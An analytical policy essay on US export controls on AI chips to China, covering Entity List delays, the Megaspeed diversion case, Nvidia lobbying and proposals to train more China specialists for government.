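Reading Chinese records helps enforcement only if officials act on what they learn. In 2025 the interagency committee that decides on the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but BIS had not published the listings by June 2026, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). The sources said that officials also left off dozens of firms they had identified as selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of worsening relations with Beijing.

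Somebody had gathered enough evidence to persuade the committee, so a lack of linguists cannot explain the delay. Some people conclude from cases like this that politics decides the rules and hiring more China specialists would change little.

### Who shaped the October 2022 controls

The 2022 controls seem to show the opposite, because a small group of researchers proposed a policy and then joined the government that adopted it. CSET opened at Georgetown University in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence services' research agency and worked at an Oxford institute that studied threats to human survival. In September 2020 he urged Congress to work with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. He joined the White House in 2021 and left to run RAND in mid-2022, a few months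 before BIS published the rules.

Saif Khan, who had trained in physics and law, wrote much of CSET's work on chips. In a 2020 paper, he and Carrick Flynn argued that democracies should withhold chipmaking machines from China so that it would have to keep buying advanced chips from them. Khan moved to the National Security Council (NSC) in April 2021, where he worked under Tarun Chhabra, a lawyer who had also been at CSET. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a commission created by Congress, and Matheny was a member. In 2021 the commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Jake Sullivan rejected that target as too modest in his September 2022 speech.

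Most of these people were lawyers or had technical backgrounds, but they had access to China specialists. CSET employed researchers who read Chinese, ran its own translation service and produced the study of Chinese military purchases that recommended controls based on a chip's features. The NSC's China staff included Rush Doshi, whose 2021 book on Chinese strategy drew on Communist Party texts in the original. How much Doshi or his colleagues contributed to the chip rules is not public. CSET's published work on self-reliance mostly examined whether Chinese firms could build the machines, with less on how ministries and cities would pay customers to switch.

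The drafters also kept the text from outsiders. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Congress in February 2023 that BIS had chosen its legal basis to avoid seeking public comments before publishing. Secrecy had a practical advantage, because buyers stockpile when they expect a ban. Chinese technology companies bought $16 billion worth of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025 in anticipation of a ban, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). But secrecy also prevented outside specialists on Chinese industrial policy from criticising the draft. Hiring more specialists inside the government would have helped, if the drafters had consulted them.

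### The criticism of the funders

The best-known criticism of these connections is a 2023 article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and therefore to preventing human extinction. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers, and whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy. The article argued that longtermists had strongly influenced Washington's chip policy since 2019 and had helped start a confrontation that would hurt both countries. It cited the careers of Matheny, Khan and their colleagues, and the similarity between CSET's papers and the rule's references to supercomputers for nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

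The careers show influence, but the shared language is weak evidence of it. BIS put several Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List in 2015 over nuclear weapons work, four years before CSET existed. In 2018, Washington cut off ZTE and began pressing the Netherlands over lithography machines. Matt Pottinger, a former China correspondent who speaks Mandarin, was shaping China policy on the NSC at the time. The philanthropists' money seems to have paid for the detailed design of a policy that both parties were already moving towards, and for people who could carry it out.

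Not all of CSET's work on China favoured confrontation. Helen Toner, who had lived in Beijing before joining CSET, wrote with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding in 2023 that Americans overrated Chinese AI and should not cite it as a reason to avoid regulation. Longtermists disagree about their movement's record. Some remember CSET mainly for calming exaggerated fears of China, while others regard the chip controls as plainly hawkish. One explanation from inside the movement is that people became more hawkish after they went to work in Washington, where it is risky to say that there is no hurry to beat China.

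The criticism is stronger when it is about who could object. Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND, which supports controls. A researcher who suspected in 2021 that the policy would backfire would have had fewer places to study the question. This biases what knowledge gets produced, and training more China specialists with the same money might not remove the bias.

### Lobbying over chip sales

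Chip companies had their own access to the White House. The KIOS report, from April 2025, describes controls on Nvidia's H20 chip that officials had prepared for months and were ready to impose that week. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head, and the White House put the plan on hold. One source said the change followed Nvidia's promise to invest in American data centres. But any effect the dinner had lasted only a few days. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it on 9 April, the day the story appeared, that the H20 needed a licence.

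The reversal in July lasted longer. "I think some CEOs talked the president into it," Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). His Republican colleague Todd Young saw an honest argument for the sales, since blocking them could give ground to Chinese chipmakers. An official could have made the same decision by accepting that argument or by giving in to Nvidia, so we can't infer the reason from the decision alone.

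The administration did hear from people who knew China. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Mediafax's *SUA*, BIS had received instructions in the preceding months to avoid tough measures against Beijing, and 20 security experts and former officials, including Pottinger, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to protest the H20 sales as a strategic mistake that endangered America's economic and military advantage in AI. The administration went ahead, and within weeks Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip. The passage Mediafax quotes from the letter contains no prediction of this, so Lutnick could have taken the letter seriously and still not foreseen it.

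Lobbying works better on an agency that cannot check what the lobbyist tells it. In March 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren asked Lutnick to pause all licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia. They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). Prosecutors had just charged people with smuggling servers containing Nvidia chips to China. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, the senators argued that if Nvidia could not stop customers in Southeast Asia from diverting chips, it was unlikely to control the use of chips it shipped directly to China. BIS staff who could trace buyers themselves would need fewer such assurances. This is probably the best argument that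 specialists are useful even when politics decides the rules, because the politics depends partly on who holds the information.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more than $4 billion of advanced Nvidia chips and developed data centres across Southeast Asia that served Chinese customers, reportedly including Alibaba. Renting out the computing power was not in itself illegal at the time, but American investigators suspected that Megaspeed was also sending some of the chips to China, which would have been illegal.

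In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that monitoring of possible chip diversion had led Commerce to open an investigation as early as 2024. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the later steps. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed with the Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 13 October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to Lutnick that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Lutnick thus had written notice of the kind of ownership link that BIS would hire a Chinese-speaking investigator to find.

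The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that the Commerce investigation had stopped after Nvidia contacted the investigators. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed them to ask for information and a meeting, saying that Kessler had authorised the contact. The investigators refused, and some worried that the exchange could compromise the case. Kessler told them to handle it according to the rules, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. The pause came later, at the Justice Department's request. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* notes that the Times did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the pause.

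Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* gives a less favourable account of BIS. It reports that after Teter called Kessler, BIS told the investigators to send all requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a restriction that applied to no other company. It also reports that BIS had enough evidence to proceed but made no further progress. A person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal case, so such a request would not be suspicious by itself.

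BIS could have listed Megaspeed despite a criminal case, because a listing needs only reasonable cause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted the company listed for months, and that "Commerce has the pen". Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) calls this an unusually public rebuke of a fellow Cabinet member. State, Defense and Treasury could outvote the other members of the listing committee. Either the committee never voted or Commerce, which chairs it, did not publish the result.

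The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* cites an Axios report that President Trump approved action against suspected chip diverters in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick stalled it. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* adds that Lutnick warned the president of a trade war, and that a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him. The Times also reported that Lutnick had tried to weaken limits on Chinese access to chips while a client of his family's financial firm prepared to run a data centre for Tencent. According to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule*, it found no evidence that the firm's business had influenced him, and the department said he had fully divested.

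Commerce listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November. Two weeks earlier, news outlets had reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, whom American officials suspected of spying for China. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, officials disagreed about the evidence, and the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Lutnick had reportedly already received a classified memo about the relationship in the spring. The timing suggests that Commerce acted more because of the publicity than because of new knowledge.

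Nobody has proved the original suspicion. Megaspeed says inspections by the United States, Malaysia and Nvidia found no violations, and prosecutors have announced no charges. The company also says Singapore closed its inquiry without acting against it, but HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞* reports that, according to Singapore's ministry, the investigation continues.

The Megaspeed listing may contain a mistake. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the NSC under President Biden, noticed that Commerce had left out a designation it had given Chinese companies it suspected of getting AI chips. The designation extends a listing to chips made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. McGuire therefore thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole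 for lower-performance chips* argues that the listing still matters, because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips and Megaspeed's licence applications now face a presumption of denial. McGuire did not know whether the omission was an oversight or deliberate.

### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

Rhodium Group calls the remote-access rule of November 2026 "Bessent's Commerce coup" because the Treasury and the NSC wrote it and directed its release. BIS itself described the rule in its *News and Updates* (2026) as "written by and at the direction of" the two bodies, although it appeared in Kessler's name. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself this way, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. WilmerHale sees a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue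 the rule.

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group was already working on the rule in late August, so the scandal did not create it. But the scandal weakened Lutnick, and the rule appeared a week after the Times report and days before Trump met Xi Jinping.

BIS had known for years that Chinese companies rented American chips abroad, so it did not need a China specialist to discover the gap. But it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it lacked the legal authority to control computing services. The Treasury and the NSC went ahead without the bill. Politics can thus override expertise to tighten a control as well as to loosen one, and in this case the resulting rule may be easier to challenge in court. WilmerHale also notes that the rule never defines "remote access".

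### When expertise did change a listing

Research by people who read Chinese has sometimes preceded an Entity List addition. In March 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, used Chinese government and company documents to identify factories that had taken Uyghur workers under state transfer schemes. That July BIS added 11 companies to the list over abuses in Xinjiang, including several that were in the report. These listings concerned human rights, not AI, but investigators use the same research method to trace chips.

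In March 2025 BIS listed 80 organisations, including six subsidiaries of Inspur, China's largest server maker. Some of the subsidiaries had allegedly helped Inspur get round its own listing. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* does not say who traced them, so it could have been a linguist, an American supplier or an intelligence agency. At the time, the White House wanted to put pressure on Beijing. Two months later, Commerce drafted a list that included CXMT and subsidiaries of SMIC and YMTC, but the politics had changed. Officials argued that publishing the list could upset the trade talks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration could add CXMT and other Chinese chipmakers*.

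### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

A shortage of knowledge and a failure to use it should affect the Entity List differently. If BIS lacked people who could identify Chinese buyers, the committee would have few names to approve, whereas a political obstacle would leave approved names unpublished. The second pattern fits 2025 and 2026, when the committee approved more than 100 companies and BIS published nothing for 13 months. Annual figures for approvals and publications since 2018 would show how often this happens. They would miss the main harm from a shortage of linguists, which is that some suppliers are never identified.

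Officials who know too little should make mistakes of every kind, such as listing the wrong company or missing an obvious one, while officials under political pressure should mostly err towards what their superiors want. The designation missing from the Megaspeed listing offers a small test. If officials overlooked it, they could add it in a short notice once McGuire pointed it out, so a long delay would suggest that Commerce left it out deliberately.

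Dated documents would be the best evidence of whether officials lacked knowledge or disregarded it. Two Democratic members of Congress have demanded that Lutnick preserve all records of decisions on Nvidia's exports. A memo from before July 2025 warning that China might refuse to buy the H20 would show that officials had the knowledge and disregarded it. If the files contain no such forecast, it is more likely that officials didn't ask anyone who could have written one.

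The same records could explain the Megaspeed delay. Lutnick's reported reason for waiting was that action could start a trade war with China, which is a prediction about Beijing. Beijing has so far responded mildly to the remote-access rule, which is evidence against that prediction but doesn't disprove it. If Lutnick didn't consult anyone who studies the Chinese Commerce Ministry, a lack of knowledge was partly responsible for the delay. If specialists told him the risk was small and he waited anyway, hiring more of them would not have sped up the listing.

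## Proposals to train and employ more specialists

Several American groups warn that officials may soon have no China specialists to consult, because too few Americans are learning about China to replace those who will retire. These groups are field-builders, people and funders who try to enlarge a field of work by creating training, jobs and institutions for it. Most of them focus on diplomacy, war or AI safety and rarely mention export controls, so the people they train might never work on chip rules.

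### The size of the shortage

Field-builders most often quote the number of American students in China. The US-China Education Trust's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) puts it at fewer than 2,000 a year, down from 11,000 in 2019. The Trust, a Washington non-profit that promotes exchanges, expects a critical shortage of specialists with long experience of China within a decade if the trend continues. The US embassy in Beijing funded the study.

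Open Doors, an annual survey of American universities, counted 1,749 students who earned credit in China in 2023–24, about 85 per cent fewer than in the last years before the pandemic, according to The Straits Times' *Should young Americans study in China?* That was the first full academic year after China reopened its borders. The count had partly recovered from a few hundred during the closure and may have risen since. The survey leaves out Americans who enrol directly at a Chinese university for a whole degree, who are among the most likely to become specialists.

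Student numbers are a poor guide to how many specialists the country needs. Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, estimated in 2022 that think tanks and similar employers had about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26 who wanted to use their Chinese. Even with only 2,000 students, there would be 80 for each opening, although government, universities and companies also hire. Any shortage is therefore among people who read Chinese well and stay for years, and nobody seems to count them regularly.

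In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schneider asked philanthropists to pay for more research on China. He guessed that about 700 people outside government did such work, and warned that some of his numbers could be wrong by a factor of two. His summary places all 700 in the United States, but his fuller account includes academics in other countries, and the American groups it lists add up to only about 440. He counted five people working on Chinese semiconductor policy, compared with nearly 6,000 economists who he thought contributed to the debate over American interest rates.

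The count of five is out of date, judging by how many research groups now publish estimates of Huawei's output. Nobody seems to have repeated the count.

Similar warnings were made decades ago. In 1977 Michel Oksenberg, a China scholar on the National Security Council staff, wrote to his boss that unless the government acted, it would not have 25 to 35 first-rate China analysts aged 40 to 55 within 15 or 20 years. Schneider cites the memo as a sign of long neglect, but it could equally show that the United States has managed with a shortage for decades. Oksenberg thought a few dozen people in the right posts would be enough, a much smaller target than restoring 11,000 students.

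The US government caused some of its current shortage of specialists. *美國涉華人才斷層* (2026), from the US-based Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, reports that the government has dismissed several China specialists since President Trump returned to office and that others have left.

### Why fewer Americans go

Washington has suspended or closed most of the programmes that paid for study in mainland China. The US-China Education Trust lists the Fulbright and Boren fellowships, two language scholarships and the Peace Corps among them. Students are often reluctant to take Chinese government money instead. Universities have also withdrawn, and the University of North Carolina ended its study-abroad programme in China in August 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow's China Experts* (2026). Rosie Levine, who directs the Trust, and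 Rush Doshi, formerly of the National Security Council, wrote the piece.

The Trust found that some state laws have led public universities to stop ordering books and datasets from China. This could hurt export enforcement more than the loss of exchange students, because researchers who trace chip smugglers depend on Chinese company records and procurement data.

Students also fear for their careers. Many government jobs require a security clearance, which involves a background investigation. The Trust reports a widespread belief that time in China will prevent a student from getting a clearance, while agencies say they struggle to recruit people who know the country. Isaac Stone Fish, who studied and lived in China in the 2000s and now runs the consultancy Strategy Risks, told Pak (*Xi said China would welcome American students for exchanges. What's the reality?*, 2026) that he can't recommend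 following his path. He thinks China has become more repressive and that having lived there is now a liability in Washington.

Levine has said there is no clear evidence that studying in China affects the chance of approval, the Taiwanese financial site cnyes reported in *安全審查嚇退學子* (2026). Approval rates could not settle the question, because they exclude people who never applied. Applicants who have studied in China also expect longer waits, and some will take another job before they get a decision.

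The American guidelines for security clearances do not disqualify anyone simply for having studied in China. They direct investigators to consider whether an applicant's ties to foreigners could expose the applicant to pressure. An American who shared a flat with Chinese students, worked for a Chinese company and still writes to former colleagues has much more to explain than one who spent a semester in a dormitory for foreigners, but probably understands Chinese managers better. The investigation is also harder for Americans with relatives in China, who often speak the best Chinese.

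The US government has sent mixed signals about studying in China. ChinaFile's *Why Is the FBI Investigating Americans Who Study in China?* (2019) discusses reports that the FBI had questioned at least five Americans who had attended Yenching Academy, a master's programme at Peking University, to find out whether Chinese intelligence had recruited them. The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students' careers?* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the FBI was trying to calm the fear that travel to China harms careers. The Trust acknowledges that Chinese intelligence officers have approached American students and recruited a few.

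BIS could pay people without security clearances to read Chinese tenders and company registers, which are public. Its criminal investigators and the officials who read intelligence about smuggling would still need clearances.

At the September 2026 summit in Washington, Xi Jinping invited 100,000 young Americans to visit China over five years. That is 20,000 a year, more than the nearly 15,000 who studied there at the peak around 2012. However, most trips under Xi's earlier scheme lasted one to three weeks, and the Trust does not expect them to add to the supply of specialists any time soon. Levine and Doshi would rather have Xi personally endorse a few established programmes such as Fulbright, because they think China's security services would then leave the participants alone. They cite a board, created by Americans in 1968 to send scholars to the Soviet Union, that kept operating through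 the worst years of the Cold War.

### What Washington could do

The Trust makes eight recommendations:

1. Senior American officials should say publicly that they support study in China.
2. Americans should press Chinese officials and universities to admit researchers in the social sciences and humanities.
3. Federal agencies should explain how the clearance process treats time in China, and say that study there does not disqualify an applicant.
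4. Universities and officials should write guidance for travellers, including how to recognise an approach from Chinese intelligence.
5. Universities should apply lighter research-security rules to the humanities and social sciences than to science and engineering.
6. American academic centres in China should receive support and host scholars from other universities.
7. The two governments should hold regular talks about education, and American institutions in China should share information.
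8. Washington should restore the suspended programmes and create a new fellowship for serious scholars of China.

The Trust gives no cost estimates, but only the last of these proposals would need much new money. The third is probably the most useful for export controls, because it would help BIS recruit people who already know China, and agencies could publish the guidance within months. The Trust does not seem to have had BIS in mind. The bodies it consulted include the FBI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, the State Department's China House and two House committees, but not BIS or its parent, the Commerce Department.

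*America's China Expertise Gap as a Strategic Vulnerability* (2026), published by China-US Focus, proposes more expensive measures. The site's publisher, a Hong Kong foundation that promotes better relations between the two countries, has an interest in more exchange, although the proposals would also produce better-informed American competitors. One proposal is a fellowship for 1,000 people a year that combines language training, time in China and a period of public service afterwards. It would cost $150 million to $200 million a year, or $150,000 to $200,000 per fellow, which the State Department and a Pentagon education programme would share. The existing Boren Awards already require recipients to work for the federal government for at least a year.

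China-US Focus also proposes doubling Title VI funding to about $150 million a year. Title VI is the part of American higher-education law that funds language fellowships and university centres on world regions. According to Kevin Chen (2026), in *China opens door to 100,000 American students*, the government halted this money in late 2025 and told universities that it was not a priority. About half of the $150 million would therefore only restore the earlier funding. Title VI also has to cover every region, so a good part of any increase would go to languages such as Arabic, Russian or Swahili.

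China-US Focus proposes a "China Track" in the civil service, which is the proposal closest to export policy. It is modeled on the armed forces' foreign area officers, whom the services train in a region's language and politics, send to live there and then employ on that region. The track would address former intelligence analysts' complaint to Schneider that agencies rotate people between subjects and ask for quick answers. One former CIA analyst thought the worst problem was the number of people working on China without China expertise, because demand had grown faster than training.

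China-US Focus does not estimate the cost of the track, which could be small at BIS. If each post cost $200,000 a year with benefits and overheads, twenty posts would cost $4 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the bureau's requested budget. The staff could include one person who follows the Chinese Commerce Ministry's notices and another who reviews draft rules to anticipate how Chinese firms might respond.

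### What philanthropists could pay for

Schneider proposes subsidising junior posts at existing think tanks for young people with fluent Mandarin, and offering some students a summer internship, a paid year of study in Taiwan and a job on their return. He thinks $10 million over two years could double the number of young analysts entering the field, which he puts at about 25 a year. That would mean 50 more analysts over the two years, at $200,000 each. A reviewer who had spent almost a decade at a leading Washington think tank doubted that money alone would be enough, because many institutions prefer to spend on senior scholars and their travel, and advised funders to avoid those that neglect junior staff.

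Schneider also wants a searchable archive of Chinese government documents and a translation model trained on them, each for a few million dollars. General AI models now do most of what the translation model would do. The archive could still be valuable, because cities and ministries publish their rules on many separate sites and sometimes remove them. An analyst could use it to compare this year's compute-voucher guide from Yizhuang with an earlier one and see whether the zone had ever paid more for domestic chips. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang, whom Schneider quotes, told Congress that collecting and translating such documents was tedious but the hardest part was having the context to interpret them.

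His largest proposal is a new institute modelled on CSET. He attributes the centre's success to its $55 million founding grant, which for five years let researchers buy data, run surveys and answer officials' questions without constant fundraising. He says the new institute would need at least about $3 million a year for three years. That is roughly a quarter of CSET's annual budget, so an institute with only that minimum funding would lack some of the features he credits for CSET's success.

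He gives the example of Saif Khan, who became a leading authority on American chip policy after only two years at CSET. This is good evidence that a well-funded institute can produce experts quickly, but Khan's expertise was in the chip supply chain. An institute modelled on CSET would produce experts on Chinese ministries only if its founders hired and trained people for that, which may take longer.

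Schneider's proposal to place mid-career specialists directly in the executive branch and Congress would probably improve export rules the most, but he gives it the least detail. He says existing fellowships often bring in only two China-focused people a year, and his sentence about what more of them would achieve is incomplete.

### Advice and fellowships from the AI-safety community

80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that advises people on careers that do the most good, recommends work on China mainly to promote cooperation. In *China-related AI safety and governance*, it guesses that fewer than 100 people worldwide work full-time on improving coordination between China and the West on AI. Most of the jobs it suggests are in safety research at Chinese companies and universities, translation, or research groups concerned with the long term. The suggested job most likely to influence chip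 rules is China analyst at an American or British think tank, since people in such posts testify before Congress's US-China commission. 80,000 Hours has not investigated China-focused jobs inside governments, where officials write the rules.

It describes its own investigation as shallow and predicts that the typical person who takes this path will have little impact, because four conditions must all hold. The person must be in the right place at the right time and have good judgement, AI must turn out to matter greatly, and the coordination problem must be solvable but not about to solve itself. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, all four would hold one time in 16.

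It also warns that someone who acts alone in a delicate negotiation could set back everyone else's efforts, and that a safety researcher at a Chinese AI company might end up helping the company build stronger models faster. Several of the employers it mentions, including Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of AI, are on the Entity List, and it cautions that working for them could make an American clearance harder to get. A reader who followed its advice on cooperation could therefore lose the chance to work on export controls.

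The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, funds doctoral students through its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*. Each fellow receives five years of tuition, $40,000 a year to live on and a $10,000 research fund. A fellow therefore costs at least $210,000 plus tuition, close to the cost of one of Schneider's junior analysts. The research priorities concern reducing risk between the two countries, and the suggested topics include arms control and contacts between scientists but not export controls.

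The institute also gave $252,000 in general support to a research group at the university, according to Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023). The group aims to reduce global risks from competition between the United States and China, especially those from AI. Its own fellowship lasts three months, part-time, and is open only to Oxford graduate students and affiliated researchers, according to Effective Altruism's *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*. That is long enough to write a policy paper and meet people in the field, but too short to learn Chinese. The fellowship would suit students who already know either China or AI and need some knowledge of the other.

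### Which proposals reach the people who write the rules

| Proposal | Price | Where the people would probably work |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer guidance on clearances | Mostly staff time | Any agency that handles secrets, including BIS |
| "China Track" in the civil service | Not given | Federal agencies, and BIS if it creates posts |
| 1,000 fellowships a year with public service | $150–200 million a year | Federal agencies, probably State and Defense first |
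| Mid-career placements in government | Not given | Executive branch and Congress |
| Subsidised junior think-tank posts | $10 million over two years | Research that officials read |
| New institute on CSET's model | At least $9 million over three years | Research, and sometimes government later |
| Doubled Title VI funding | About $75 million a year more | Universities |
| Doctoral fellowships on AI governance | $210,000 a person, plus tuition | Research on cooperation |
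| Career advice from 80,000 Hours | Free to the reader | Mostly research on safety and cooperation |

Research from outside government can still influence the rules, as CSET's did, but only if officials read it. Training more academics is a less effective way to influence policy. Schneider notes that regional specialists were eager to help the government early in the Cold War but withdrew after Vietnam, and that universities now reward journal articles over advice to officials. Doubling Title VI funding without also creating government posts might produce more scholars who write mainly for each other.

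Funders who want cooperation may also have reason not to place people at BIS. Given the mistrust that Zilan Qian describes, a fellowship that supplied staff to the bureau could lose its access in China. It may therefore be better to train the two groups in separate programmes, even if they attend the same language classes.

### Years of training, months of policy

The State Department estimates that American diplomats need about 2,200 class hours, or 88 weeks of full-time study, to reach a professional level in Mandarin. A Future of Life fellow who started in 2026 would finish in 2031. Chip rules change much faster, as the reversals of 2025 and 2026 showed, so no one could design a training programme around a particular rule.

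Specialists' knowledge of China stays useful longer than knowledge of BIS's thresholds. Someone who had understood the Cyberspace Administration's case against Micron would have been useful when the agency targeted Nvidia two years later, however BIS had changed its thresholds in between. But knowledge of individual officials and subsidy rates goes out of date sooner, and specialists need to keep returning to China to renew it.

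Specialists may be most useful for forecasting about six months to two years ahead, when much of the Chinese response to a new control takes place. Former intelligence officials told Schneider that secret information improves forecasts one to three months ahead, but that the advantage fades quickly after three to six, while the experts Tetlock studied did badly at long-range questions. The six-month to two-year period lies between these limits. Nobody has tested specialists on chip policy over that period, so this is only a guess.

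The US government could also find specialists without waiting for students to graduate. It could rehire those it dismissed. Foundations could pay universities to release academics from teaching for a year, as Schneider suggests, and the National Committee on US-China Relations already trains about 20 China scholars every two years to make their work useful to policymakers. These measures would take only months, but they would not replace the specialists who retire in the 2030s, which is the Trust's concern.

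### Whether jobs would be waiting

Agencies complain that they cannot find China specialists, and young specialists complain that they cannot find jobs. Both can be right, because the unfilled jobs are mostly in government and require a security clearance that can take a year or more, while there are few jobs that anyone can apply for. Schneider says that candidates for think tank jobs usually need an expensive master's degree and six months or more of poorly paid internships, and then start on a salary that does little to reduce their debts. He thinks people from wealthy families are over-represented as a result. World Journal reports that Mark Lambert, a former State Department coordinator for China and a member of the Trust's working group, says young people conclude the cost is too high.

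The proposed 1,000 fellows a year would need far more posts than exist. The 370 or so enforcement posts that BIS has requested could not absorb one year's fellows. If the State and Defense departments took most of the fellows, few would reach BIS. If no department created posts for them, many would do their compulsory year in whatever federal job they could get and then leave for business.

Even if Washington restored every programme, Kevin Chen, a researcher in Singapore, finds it unclear how the graduates could contribute while the government is cutting its research units. Working in China instead has become harder. Ker Gibbs, who spent 30 years in business there and now teaches in San Francisco, tells students who ask about careers in China that he doesn't see the opportunities, because a mature Chinese economy has less demand for foreign expertise.

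This suggests creating the posts before expanding the training. If BIS advertised a few jobs for people who read Chinese, students would see that years of language study could lead to work, and the jobs would cost little if nobody suitable applied. Expanding the training first risks producing specialists who then spend a decade on short contracts. But an official can cancel a post in a week, and the recent dismissals will make students slow to trust new ones.

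### Programmes in other countries

Schneider thinks Britain, Germany, Japan and India have even fewer analysts of China than the United States. The British government promised in its *Integrated Review Refresh* (2023) to double funding for China expertise across government, including Mandarin training. The Netherlands has a China Knowledge Network, through which ministries pay researchers to answer their questions. The Dutch approach suits export controls well because officials who license ASML's machines can get answers without becoming specialists, though they still have to think of the questions.

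Philanthropic money is also going to Europe. Of the five doctoral fellows named by the Future of Life Institute, one is at an American university and the others are in Oxford, Cambridge, London and Denmark. Europeans can usually work in China without worrying about an American security clearance, but they face risks too, as Beijing's sanctions on MERICS showed in 2021.

### Evidence that training works

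None of these programmes seems to have published a real evaluation. The Future of Life Institute says its fellows have joined leading institutions, but it gives no figures and does not say how they would have done without the money. Kristy Loke, one of its two 2026 fellows, was already established enough to report on the Shanghai AI conference for the Asia Society that summer. The institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme's direction.

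CSET has the best record of placing people, several of whom went on to the White House. Schneider also credits it with correcting a figure for Chinese government spending on AI that was about a hundred times too high and had reached speeches by senior Pentagon officials. The centre's influence on the chip rules is harder to count as a success, because people still disagree about whether the rules work.

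Schneider admits that his estimates of the benefit are guesses. He gives an 80 to 90 per cent chance that philanthropic research can influence policy towards China, a 75 to 90 per cent chance that more money would improve the research, and a 40 to 60 per cent chance that better engagement with China could substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. Multiplied as if independent, these come to between 24 and 49 per cent. The three estimates do not include the chance that officials would use the better research to choose better policies, the step that failed in several of the chip decisions of 2025.

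Soviet studies offers the longest comparison. The CIA had 12 Russian speakers on its staff in 1948. The government and private foundations then spent decades building the field, and Schneider says this greatly improved American policy and lowered the risk of war. He may be right, but few of the resulting specialists foresaw the Soviet collapse, and he leaves open for future research whether the spending reached diminishing returns.

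A programme could learn more about its effect by comparing the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, since the two groups would be nearly alike at the start. Five years later it could count how many in each group read Chinese at work and how many had government jobs, and measure how accurately each group forecast Chinese decisions. The Pentagon tracks Boren recipients until they complete their service, so it has some of the data for Americans who studied other countries. A doctoral programme with five fellows is too small for such a comparison, but one with 1,000 places a year could do this with its first few classes.
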